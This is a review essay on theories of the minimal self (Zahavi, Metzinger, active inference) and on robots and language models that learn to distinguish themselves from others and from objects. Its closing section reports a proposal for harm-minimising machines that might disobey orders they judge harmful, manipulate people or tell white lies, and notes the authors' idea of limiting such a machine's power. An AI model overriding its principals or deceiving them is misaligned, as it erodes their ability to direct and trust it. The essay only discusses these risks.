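Zahavi and Kriegel (2016), in *For-Me-Ness: What It Is and What It Is Not*, compare seeing an apple with remembering a banana. The objects and the mental acts differ, but in both cases it is like something *for you* to have the experience. Zahavi and Kriegel call this common feature for-me-ness and claim that it is part of what every experience is like. This is stronger than the modest reading, on which for-me-ness means only that an experience needs a subject, as horse-riding needs a horse.

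They agree with Hume that nobody finds a self among the things they experience. For-me-ness concerns how things appear, and people can grasp it only by noticing what stays the same across experiences such as tasting a lemon and smelling mint. It requires neither language nor a concept of oneself, so they attribute it to every conscious animal.

In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, Zahavi (2018) supports the view with an argument about self-recognition. The physicist Ernst Mach once boarded a tram, noticed a shabby-looking teacher at the other end, and later realised he had been looking at himself in a mirror. To realise this, Mach had to match something about the man in the mirror, such as a raised arm, with something he already knew about himself. If he could know that his own arm was raised only by recognising some further object as himself, that recognition would also depend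 on something he already knew about himself, and so on. Zahavi concludes that some self-awareness must come before any such recognition, and that it can't consist in picking out an object.

The argument shows that self-recognition needs a starting point, but not that the starting point is a feature of all experience. A self-notion in Perry's sense would also stop the regress. It relies on signals that normally come only from the creature's own body, and a beetle could have one without having any experiences.

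Zahavi and Kriegel also stress that they are describing experience, not explaining what causes it. Their account is therefore compatible with the idea that a self-model could produce for-me-ness. Zahavi rejects a different idea, that people first have experiences that appear to nobody and make them their own only by reflecting on them.

### A model that its owner can't recognise

Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, summarises a theory on which no selves exist. Organisms exist, and some have a conscious model of themselves as a whole, which includes their bodily sensations, emotions and thoughts. People experience the contents of this model simply as themselves, because they can't attend to the earlier processing that builds it. Metzinger calls this transparency. In a roughly similar way, most dreamers take the dream for reality, whereas lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming. Metzinger expects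 that people would stop feeling like selves if they came to experience their whole self-model as a model.

In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, Metzinger (2008) illustrates the idea with phantom limbs. Many people who have lost an arm still feel it, and some feel that it is paralysed. The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran had such patients put their healthy hand in a box with a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where the missing hand would be. When they tried to move both hands together, some felt the phantom move. There was no limb to move, so the change must have been in the patient's model of the body.

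This is good evidence that a model shapes how people experience their bodies. It doesn't show that the model makes the experience theirs, because a patient whose phantom limb feels frozen is just as much the one who feels it.

The two theories conflict most directly over whether a system with no self-model could experience a single unified world as present now. Metzinger calls this simpler form of consciousness "Selfless Snapshot Consciousness". For Zahavi it is impossible, because a world can't appear without appearing to someone.

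### Perspective, agency and ownership in a hierarchy

Limanowski and Blankenburg translate Metzinger's theory into predictive terms. Their generative model has a single hidden cause at the top, the minimal phenomenal self. It has basic features of selfhood below that, such as agency, the first-person perspective and the sense of where one is, and the separate senses at the bottom. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, and prediction errors pass upwards until some level can account for them.

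Suppose a woman turns towards a voice and finds the speaker slightly further left than she expected. Her brain can correct its estimate of the direction, so the highest level of its model doesn't have to change. Limanowski and Blankenburg explain the rubber hand illusion similarly. The brain revises its estimate of where the hand is and what it looks like, but the participant still feels like one person with an ordinary body.

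In the simplest sense, perspective is the point from which a person sees and hears. It is usually where people feel they are, but the two locations can differ in some neurological patients, who still seem to feel like selves. Limanowski and Blankenburg therefore represent the two separately. Zahavi and Kriegel object that a geometrical viewpoint has nothing to do with subjectivity, since a security camera has one too. But Limanowski and Blankenburg also recognise a stronger kind of perspective, the centring of experience on a subject, which they attribute to the model as a whole.

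Agency matters because a system that chooses what to sense next has to represent what its actions will do. This is also why participants in the rubber hand experiment must keep still. If they moved, they would see that the rubber hand didn't follow, and the illusion would end.

Limanowski and Blankenburg give ownership, or "mineness", no place of its own in the hierarchy. They follow the philosopher Jakob Hohwy in treating it as the result of successful prediction at every level. This is the least convincing part of the account. Accurately predicting a fan's hum doesn't make the sound part of the listener, and a man surprised by a sudden bang is still the one who hears it. Successful prediction therefore seems insufficient for ownership of the body, and for-me-ness doesn't seem to require it. A defender could reply that the man's brain still predicts where he is when the bang comes, but that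 would explain mineness by a prediction about him rather than by successful prediction in general.

### How many divisions a minimal self needs

On Metzinger's theory, a self-model first divides what a system represents into self and world, and the two classes arise together. The system can represent its relations to objects and to other people only after this division. Dividing self from world is therefore enough for a minimal self, and the three-way division into self, other and environment builds on it.

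Limanowski and Blankenburg take a similar position. They suggest that people understand others partly by simulating the others' self-models, which requires already having a self-model. They also write that distinguishing one's own actions from those of other organisms is crucial for being a self. This distinction doesn't require a three-way partition into self, other and environment, because a system can class other organisms' actions as "not mine", along with the wind.

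If Zahavi is right, the experience of being a minimal self needn't contain either partition. A creature that had experiences would have for-me-ness even if it experienced no contrast between itself and anything else. Its brain might need a two-way partition to produce those experiences, but that would be a discovery about what causes them. Partitions would matter more for having a concept of oneself, which Friston's question also covers.

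These answers differ partly because the authors mean different things by a minimal self. Zahavi means only that a person's experiences appear to that person in a way they appear to nobody else. Someone running for a bus has a minimal self in this sense while thinking about the bus, without thinking about owning the experience of running. Metzinger's "selfhood" includes feeling that one is someone, that one stays the same over time, and that one's experiences form a coherent whole. A conscious creature could lack all of this and still have a minimal self in Zahavi's sense.

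The claim that no selves exist is also less of a threat to Zahavi than it sounds, because Zahavi doesn't believe in a separate thing that owns experiences either. Zahavi thinks a significant part of the dispute with people who deny the self is about words. But the two sides still disagree about whether a world could appear to nobody, which isn't a question about words.

### Treating the whole organism as the model

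A 2018 paper in the philosophy journal *Topoi* tries to combine the free energy theory with Zahavi's view that mineness is built into experience. It starts from the problem that all living things keep their free energy low, including plants, which almost certainly feel nothing, so something else must explain mineness.

The paper proposes that an organism's capacity to act to meet its own needs has to work together with its capacity to track how its movements change what it senses. When a hungry person bites into a lemon, for example, the feel of the teeth and the sour taste follow predictably from the bite, and hunger makes the result matter to the person. The paper adds the condition from Friston's 2018 essay that the organism must anticipate the consequences of its actions.

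Treating the self as the brain's best guess creates a difficulty for this project. If a woman's brain had to infer whose pain it was, she could be wrong about who is in pain. She can't be, although people can be wrong about which hand is theirs. The paper avoids this difficulty by applying the term "self-model" to the whole organism, which is a model in the sense that its body and habits fit its way of life, much as a dancer's muscles come to fit dancing. The rubber hand illusion is then a mistake about the body as an object and doesn't affect the participant's own point of view.

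This makes the two theories compatible, but only by changing what a self-model is. For Metzinger, a self-model is something that the brain represents, whereas an organism can be a self-model in the *Topoi* sense without representing itself. The division between self and world also becomes a boundary that the organism maintains by acting, as a cell maintains its membrane, and it need not be a partition within a model. The paper leaves its main step as a hypothesis and gives no reason why an organism with needs, feedback and foresight couldn't regulate itself without feeling anything.

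### Reports of selfless experience

If Metzinger is right, people might sometimes be conscious without any sense of self. Some patients with schizophrenia report that someone else has put thoughts into their minds. In his 2003 book, Metzinger interprets these as conscious thoughts without ownership. Zahavi and Kriegel reply that the patients complain because the thoughts occur in *their* minds. The patients may have lost the sense of producing or endorsing the thoughts while keeping the sense of undergoing them.

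The patient DP is a harder case. He saw everything normally, but then had to work out that he was the one seeing it. The philosopher Timothy Lane concluded that DP's experiences seemed to DP to belong to nobody until he worked this out. Zahavi and Kriegel answer that DP still had access to those experiences in a way nobody else did, so for-me-ness remained.

That answer protects their view, but it also means that no report could count against for-me-ness, because anyone who describes a selfless experience must have had some special access to it. Zahavi accepts that a richer kind of mineness, a feeling of warmth and familiarity towards one's own thoughts, can disappear. Most people who report losing themselves probably mean that they lost this feeling.

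Experienced meditators can produce related states on purpose. *Self-Boundary Dissolution in Meditation* describes an early case study of one highly skilled meditator. The changes included weaker feelings of agency, ownership, location and perspective, and a weaker distinction between self and other. In a later study, researchers interviewed 46 meditators who averaged 3,832 hours of practice. According to *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, their loss of boundaries depended mainly on changes in agency and, to a lesser extent, location.

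Several features in the middle of Limanowski and Blankenburg's hierarchy thus seem to fade together, as one would expect if they shared a cause. But the interviews can't show whether that cause had stopped operating or the meditators had stopped noticing its effects.

### Control without a felt self

Limanowski and Friston argue that the self-model keeps working even when people report no experience of being a self. In active inference, choosing an action requires beliefs about what one can control, and attention counts as an action because it involves deciding which signals to trust. A conscious person who is sitting still but directing their attention is therefore still modelling their own control.

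One possible explanation for such reports is what Limanowski and Friston call "self-flattening", in which the brain stops modelling the more distant future. They doubt this explains the reports fully. They think beliefs about one's own control reach furthest into the future, so losing that reach should dull consciousness generally, as deep sleep does, and make the experience hard to remember. Yet people often describe experiences without a sense of self as vivid.

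Brain recordings give some support to this doubt. *Decoding the Self* (Röhr, Atad and colleagues, 2025) reviews an earlier analysis of meditators who dissolved their sense of boundaries on instruction. The complexity of their brain signals, measured by the number of distinct patterns, was higher across much of the brain than at rest. Complexity typically falls in sleep and under anaesthesia. It doesn't directly measure how far ahead someone is modelling, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a general reduction in consciousness.

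Limanowski and Friston therefore add "self-attenuation", a reduction in the precision that the brain assigns to evidence about itself. To move an arm, people have to briefly turn down the signals that it is still, just as the simulated bird had to turn down its hearing to sing. A selfless experience might result if the brain similarly reduced the precision of more complex evidence about the self.

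To illustrate how large the effect could be with made-up numbers, suppose that a meditator's bodily signals favour "I am here, directing my attention" over the alternative by 100 to 1, and that the noise in the signals is normally distributed. Cutting their precision to a tenth divides the logarithm of the odds by ten, which leaves odds of about 1.6 to 1. The meditator still receives the signals, but they are now only weak evidence for a self.

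The proposal needs an explanation of why this would remove the feeling of a self without disrupting behaviour. If both depended on the same weakened evidence, the meditator should also lose control of their actions. Limanowski and Friston accept that lasting attenuation would make normal action impossible and could eventually be fatal. A brief reduction that affected only complex evidence might not disturb posture and breathing. Behaviour might also continue if, as Metzinger allows, parts of the self-model can be active without being conscious. But Limanowski and Friston also argue that conscious planning involves at least a minimal awareness of oneself as an agent, so they have to treat selfless experiences as rare exceptions.

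*Consciousness in active inference* (Deane, 2021) gives a different explanation of the loss of self that some people report after taking psychedelic drugs. Deane ties consciousness to a system's running estimate of how reliably its actions will bring about the states it needs, over timescales from a single movement to a long-term plan. On this account, deep self-models stop giving experience its usual structure under the drug, but a more basic estimate of control continues and the person stays conscious. This keeps the link between consciousness and self-modelling, although the self that remains is almost as minimal as the one Zahavi describes.

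### Reduced or absent?

A person would say that there was no self whether their self-model was inactive or only too weak to notice. Remembering the episode doesn't show which was the case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Neurophenomenology* describes a study in which meditators signalled immediately after such episodes and then recounted them. They must have noticed that the episode was over, but that doesn't show that they were modelling themselves during it, just as someone woken by an alarm need not have been modelling themselves during a dreamless sleep.

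Differences in brain activity are also hard to interpret. Röhr and colleagues trained a computer program on brain recordings from 41 meditators, who alternated between dissolving their boundaries and maintaining them for 60 seconds at a time, with periods of rest. The program distinguished dissolution from rest with about 64% accuracy when it had trained on the same person and 57% when it had trained on other people (guessing would give 50%). Brain activity therefore differs between dissolution and rest, but it would differ whether the self-model had weakened or stopped.

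A drug experiment comes closer to testing the self-model. In *Ketamine reduces the neural distinction between self- and other-produced affective touch*, Kaldewaij, Salamone and colleagues (2024) gave 30 healthy people ketamine in one session and a salt solution in another. In a brain scanner, the participants stroked their own forearm, stroked a pillow, or felt an experimenter stroke their forearm. The researchers used the pillow condition to correct for the effects of moving. All the participants felt more dissociated on ketamine.

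With the salt solution, another person's touch produced a stronger response than the participant's own touch in several brain regions. Ketamine reduced this difference in the right temporoparietal cortex but didn't eliminate it. The reduction was larger in people whose self-rated awareness of their bodily signals had fallen more. This fits the idea of attenuated evidence, although the average rating didn't change.

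Other results fit less well. The difference shrank because the brain responded less to the experimenter's touch, not because its response to the participant's own touch changed. Kaldewaij and colleagues also predicted that participants would detect fainter touches while stroking themselves, but found no evidence of this. Feeling dissociated also isn't the same as feeling no self. The experiment shows that the brain's distinction between one's own touch and someone else's can weaken without disappearing. But a cancelling circuit like the one in fish could produce that distinction without any self-model.

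A more decisive experiment would adapt the test with the baby's leg and the blanket to meditators who report feeling no self. Each breath in might trigger a tap on the wrist and then a soft tone, but occasionally the tap would be left out. Researchers would measure how much a missing tap changed the brain's expectation of the tone. They would compare this with taps and tones that followed a recording of someone else's breathing, to rule out a learned link between the taps and tones themselves. If a missing tap still had a larger effect with the meditator's own breathing when the feeling of a self had gone, that would favour Limanowski and Friston. If the brain still predicted each event separately but this difference had vanished, an inactive self-model would be more likely, at least for breathing.

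Another test would be to vary the strength of the evidence. If the brain has only reduced the weight it gives to evidence about the self, stronger bodily signals, such as a firmer touch, should bring back some of the feeling in proportion. If the self-model is inactive, stronger signals should have no such graded effect, and the feeling should return only when the model restarts, as Metzinger thinks it does when people wake in the morning.

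If meditators who felt no self still had a working self-model, a model that separates self from non-self wouldn't be enough for the experience of selfhood. If their self-model had stopped working while they remained vividly conscious, Metzinger's idea of selfless consciousness would become much more plausible. Zahavi could accept either result, because each meditator would still have had an experience that nobody else could have in the same way.

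## Machines that learn to tell themselves from others and from objects

Robots can be used to test how much of the division between self, other and environment a system can learn, though not what it takes to feel like a self. They are useful for this because engineers can list what they built into a robot, whereas nobody can list everything a newborn knows before it starts to learn.

### A robot in a cot

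*Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model* describes a simulated humanoid that lies on its back under a turning mobile, like a baby in a cot. It moves its hands to random positions. A camera in its head shows its body and the mobile, and sensors measure the position and speed of its 23 joints. The simulator can identify which pixels show the robot's body, but the researchers used this information only to score the results.

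The robot's neural network has two separate internal codes, one for the self and one for the world. It uses both to reconstruct each camera image, and a mask sets how much each code contributes to each pixel. The self code must also reconstruct the joint signals. This requirement leads the network to represent the arms in the self code, because the joint signals vary with the arms' appearance but not with the mobile's.

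For the first 10,000 rounds of training, the researchers switched off the world code so that the self code could form a rough outline of the body. They then trained both codes together, and the network learned to separate the body from the mobile. It could still find the body from images alone or joint signals alone, although it did slightly worse with only images. The world code kept some information about the torso, which hardly moved.

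The division depended on both the joint signals and the order of training. Without joint signals, the network couldn't reliably separate body from world. When the researchers trained both codes from the start, the world code came to represent almost the whole scene, because compressing an image is easier than relating it to the joints. The network could have represented the division in both cases. If the divided model is the better one, the network failed to find the best model it could represent.

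The researchers then added a second layer, which predicts how the self code will change as the robot carries out a planned movement. It classified close to 90% of pixels correctly 100 time steps ahead, although its predictions of the joints began to drift after about 20 steps. Training the whole system together gave somewhat better results, but training only the second layer took about 98% fewer operations because the first stayed fixed.

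The robot learned how to divide an image into self and world, but its designers had decided in advance that there would be such a division. The first layer also learns which body is the robot's without learning which movements the robot caused, because the joint positions would still match the image if someone else lifted its arm. A person leaning over the cot would presumably go into the world code along with the mobile, since the researchers leave the distinction between self and other for later work.

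### Mirrors and twins

An earlier robot had to distinguish itself from another agent. In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) placed a humanoid called TIAGo in front of a mirror, a similar robot or a person. TIAGo had a camera and could sense the seven joints of its arm. It waved its hand left and right, pausing for a random time between movements.

Before the experiment, the researchers had trained a classifier to judge whether movement in the image was the kind the robot's own arm produces. During the experiment, a second network spent about ten seconds learning where the hand would appear for each arm position. The robot then kept waving and compared each prediction with what it saw.

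Large errors count heavily against the hypothesis "this is me". If the prediction is off by *e* in one direction and its standard deviation is σ, the log evidence falls by ½(*e*/σ)². With a standard deviation of 10 pixels, an error of 5 pixels lowers it by 0.125 and an error of 50 pixels lowers it by 12.5, a hundred times as much. The robot turned the accumulated evidence into a running estimate like the one Kahl and Kopp used for writing digits.

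TIAGo recognised itself in all 100 mirror trials, ten in each of ten positions. It also correctly rejected the other robot, which made the same movements at different times, and a person who tried to copy it. Lanillos and colleagues expect that TIAGo would mistake a perfectly synchronised partner for itself. TIAGo's arm sometimes followed the other agent's hand, as if imitating it, because the robot was moving to reduce the difference between where it expected to see its hand and where it saw a hand.

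The system could handle only one moving thing at a time, and it had only two classes, "me" and "not me". It would have classed a swaying curtain as "not me", just as it did the other robot. It also couldn't have passed the test of touching a mark seen in a mirror, because it hadn't learned how touch relates to the reflection. Lanillos and colleagues describe what the robot does as an unconscious process.

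In a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, a humanoid robot can pick itself out when another body is in view. It receives readings from its 29 joints and images from a fixed external camera. The researchers also supply outlines of the bodies in each image but don't indicate which outline is the robot's.

The robot learns from timing, without labels for "self" and "other". If its left arm is raised, one of the outlines in the current image should have a raised left arm, but an image from another moment probably contains no matching outline. The network learns to score the current image higher than images from other moments, and to do that it has to find the matching outline.

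The robot chose correctly 99.69% of the time when the other body was human and 99.50% of the time in simulations with an identical robot. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 43% and 63% when given the same scenes and joint angles. Guessing between two bodies would give 50%.

Chen and colleagues then used the robot's choices to train a model that predicts the space the robot's body will occupy in a given pose. The model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the real body. When they swapped the bodies in half of the training images, the score fell to 0.11. In a separate test, the model guided the real robot's hand to within 100 millimetres of a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts.

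The images contained the robot's body, another body and a background. The outlines had already separated the bodies from the background, so the robot learned only which body was its own, not the full three-way partition.

### When a hammer becomes part of the agent

Separating self from world can also help a robot learn other things. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In *Ego-Foresight*, Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024) added a separation between self and world to existing reinforcement-learning methods and tested whether the methods improved.

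The network summarises recent camera images as a list of numbers and reserves a small part of the list for the robot. It uses the robot's planned actions to update only that part, leaves the rest unchanged, and then tries to reconstruct a later image from the whole list. Because the reserved part is small, the network reconstructs the image best when that part holds whatever can be predicted most reliably from the actions, usually the robot's body.

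The researchers chose the size of the reserved part and usually began training with a period of random movement. The network learned what to put in that part, and the contents could change. When a simulated robot picked up a hammer, the network predicted the hammer's movement along with the arm's. It didn't do this for a door, whose movement had no consistent relation to the robot's from one attempt to the next.

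This division fits the definition of the self as the effects of one's own actions. Under that definition, the toy tied to the baby's ankle was also part of the self, and a hammer is part of the agent while the agent holds it. The network might likewise treat a partner who reliably followed the robot's movements as part of the robot.

Adding the division improved a method called DrQ-v2 in 21 of 26 simulated tasks and made it worse in none. It improved another method, TD-MPC2, in eight of ten tasks and made little difference in the other two. The overall advantage over rival methods was larger in tasks that required tools. The extended DrQ-v2 also did better overall than a method that received the robot's exact outline from the simulator, perhaps because that outline left out the tools.

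These results support the idea that separating one's own effects from the rest helps a learner. But they measure task success, not model evidence, and some of the benefit could come simply from learning to predict images. Nunes and colleagues found that performance fell when they made the reserved part larger, which suggests that the division itself contributed.

Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) reason in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* that the self is whatever changes least as a robot learns. In robots that learned a series of different tasks, part of the network stayed much more stable than in robots that practised one task, and damaging that part impaired performance. But gravity and the friction of the floor also stay the same between tasks, just as the robot's body does. The stable part could encode them too, so stability alone doesn't separate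 self from world.

### A design with no self

Esaki, Matsumura and colleagues (2024), in *Environment-Centric Active Inference*, treat the robot as one more thing in the environment. Designers usually draw a boundary around the robot and have it infer the state of its surroundings. Esaki and colleagues instead list everything that can change position independently and every position each thing can occupy, so a ball glued to a robot wouldn't count as a separate thing.

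In their experiment, the list contained two robot arms, an object to move and 15 positions, giving 15³ = 3,375 possible arrangements. The system could move either arm to a position or stop it. When the researchers put the target beyond the first arm's reach, that arm carried the object to a point between the two, and the second arm took it the rest of the way. An ordinary active inference system found no consistent plan. In another test, the second arm turned towards the target and blocked the direct route, so the new system moved the object by a detour.

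The first comparison gives the new design an advantage, because the ordinary system's model covered only the positions within the first arm's reach. An ordinary model that covered a larger environment might have done just as well. The second arm was also more like another limb than another agent, since the same program controlled both arms and gave them the same goal.

The design still contains a version of the distinction between self and other that it was meant to remove. Esaki and colleagues list what the system can control separately from what it can't, and a person could only go on the second list. Their experiment shows that two arms can cooperate without a model of "me" and "you", provided someone has already specified what the system can move.

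### Learning how many kinds of thing there are

All the systems so far have a number of classes that their designers chose. The agent in *AXIOM* (2025) learns how many kinds of object it needs while playing simple arcade games. It receives images and rewards, and has to work out the effects of its own actions. It uses four models, each of which can grow:

1. The first groups pixels into objects by colour and position.
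2. The second sorts objects into types by colour and shape.
3. The third contains simple patterns of motion, such as falling or bouncing, which all objects share.
4. The fourth predicts an object's next motion and any reward from its type, its position, the nearest other object and the agent's action.

Each model adds a component when none of its existing ones gives new data a high enough probability, up to a maximum number of components that the designers set. The threshold is the probability that an empty component would give the data, multiplied by a number that sets how readily the model grows. With made-up values of 0.01 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.001. The model then uses the best existing component if it gives the data a probability of 0.02, but adds a new one if that probability is only 0.0005.

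Every 500 frames, the agent also tries to merge components of the fourth model, using a form of Bayesian model reduction. This helps it generalise. For example, after missing a ball at several places along the bottom of the screen, it can merge these events into one rule that it loses points when a ball reaches the bottom.

The researchers compared AXIOM with two leading reinforcement-learning methods, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game, and the researchers averaged the total reward over ten runs. These are some of the results:

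| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 |

AXIOM had a higher average than both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games and tied for the highest in two. The researchers write that it did at least as well as the other two models in every game, but its average was lower than both of theirs in Drive and Cross. When the researchers tuned the distance at which objects interact, AXIOM did better than both models in those two games. AXIOM was also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

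Unlike Friston and colleagues' arcade agent, AXIOM has to learn from the images which object responds to its actions, so its problem is closer to the newborn's. But it has no class for itself or for other agents. The object it controls is one type among others, and the fourth model learns that this type's motion depends on the action. AXIOM would treat an enemy that chased the player as an object whose motion depends on what is near it, like a ball that bounces off a wall.

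When the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM added new types and had to relearn how they moved. Because it has no self, it would have had to do this even for the object it controlled. A class defined by what the agent controls could still apply after such a change, just as a baby doesn't have to rediscover its hands when someone puts mittens on them. The researchers avoided the problem by having AXIOM identify the recoloured objects by shape alone.

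AXIOM's designers also built in the assumption that the world consists of separate objects that move in simple ways and interact only occasionally. This assumption suits arcade games, as *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) notes, but it fits a carer rocking a baby much less well.

### What designers built in and what the systems learned

The table adds Gold and Scassellati's 2007 robot, which compared models of itself, other agents and inanimate objects.

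| System | Line between self and world | Separate class for other agents | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in the cot | Two codes built in, their contents learned | No | Fixed at two |
| Lanillos and colleagues | Test of "me" built in, the hand's appearance learned | No | Fixed at two |
| Chen and colleagues | Learned from matching joints and images | Outlines of bodies supplied | Fixed |
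| Nunes and colleagues | Size of the agent's part built in, its contents learned | No | Fixed at two |
| Esaki and colleagues | None, but designers list what the system controls | No | Fixed by the designers' list |
| *AXIOM* | No class for self, but the effects of actions learned | No | Object types learned, up to a maximum |
| Gold and Scassellati | Model of self built in, its members learned | Yes, built in | Fixed at three |

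No system in the table jointly learns the boundary between self and world, a class for other agents, and the number of classes. Other designs don't either, because the action-unaware agents and Kahl and Kopp's digit writer also had the relevant divisions built in, and methods that detect agents in recorded data identify them for an outside observer. These systems show that a learner can learn from experience what belongs in each part of a partition, but not that it would arrive at a three-way partition by itself.

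Researchers could test this by giving a robot a model that can add hidden causes of any kind, including causes with goals, and that keeps only those that increase the model evidence. One copy of the robot would learn among toys and a fan, and a second copy would also have people who respond to it. If the argument from model evidence is right, only the second copy should develop a class for agents. That copy might instead develop a separate class for each person, as the example of the baby's two parents suggested.

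### Whose words are these?

Another test is to ask a language model whether it wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most of the models tested fell below a baseline of 90% accuracy, which a model could reach by always answering "no" if one text in ten were its own. Most of the models rarely answered "yes" but still fell short. They also did worse on longer texts. When they had to choose which of ten models had written a text, they did little better than chance.

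Indirect measures give different results. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measures a model's uncertainty about what comes next in a text. The models were less uncertain about their own text than about another model's, even when all of them were told to write as a pirate or a scientist. A model's output can therefore depend on whether it wrote a text, without any explicit judgement about who wrote it. The model might just find its own style more familiar.

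*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that inserted words into a model's reply as if the model had produced them. The models could distinguish intended from unintended output, and the researchers conclude that the models did this by checking the words against their own earlier internal activity. This process resembles a comparator, and it would separate a model's own words from all others without showing whether those others came from a person, another model or a random generator.

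### Inferring what others want

A system can recognise that someone else moved an arm or wrote a sentence without knowing why they did it. Da Costa and colleagues propose that artificial agents should also infer other agents' models of the world, including their preferences. In active inference, an agent's preferences are among its model's predictions. To learn what a person wants, a machine would observe what the person senses and does, assume that they act to keep their free energy low, and infer the model that best explains their behaviour. It could then help to make that model's predictions come true.

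Da Costa and colleagues define an agent's well-being as the log evidence for its own model, and harm as its negative. If a woman's model assigns a probability of 90% to a comfortable room and 1% to a freezing one, the harm to her is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.1 in the comfortable room and −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6 in the freezing one. A machine designed to reduce this harm would turn on the heating.

A machine needs more than the classes "self" and "non-self" to make this calculation. With only those two, it could learn that windows tend to close when a room gets cold, but it couldn't work out the harm, because that requires evaluating the cold under her model, using what she can sense. The machine must therefore represent her as having sensations, actions and expectations of her own, unlike a fan. It must also keep her preferences separate from its own. Otherwise, a machine that runs better in the cold might conclude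 that she is comfortable.

A machine couldn't reuse its own model to understand a person, as the simulated birds did with each other, because the person's model is probably very different. Da Costa and colleagues therefore treat learning another agent's model as a structure learning problem. They expect that such a machine would be curious about people and ask them questions, because its objective rewards actions that reduce uncertainty.

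They acknowledge that something can match people's expectations without helping them, as a rock lying on the ground does. They therefore sketch a machine whose only built-in goal, modelled on the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, is to keep harm to people low. It would learn to obey people and to protect itself because both usually serve that goal. But it might disobey an order it expected to cause harm, so they suggest limiting its power to intervene until it understands what is good for people better than people do.

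Da Costa and colleagues also point out that knowing what people want could help a machine manipulate them, and that even a benevolent machine might tell white lies. Another problem is that, under their definition of harm, a man who has lived in a freezing room long enough to expect the cold would seem to suffer little harm from it. A defender of the definition could answer that the man's body still predicts warmth, but a machine would then have to infer those bodily predictions as well as the beliefs he reports.

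The proposal is still mostly theoretical. Da Costa and colleagues cite AXIOM as evidence that parts of their plan for structure learning work, but AXIOM has no class for other agents. They write that agents able to represent others with different models have yet to be developed. They don't think alignment always requires a class for other agents. For example, the bacteria in a person's gut mostly act in ways that suit the person, though they presumably have no model of the person.
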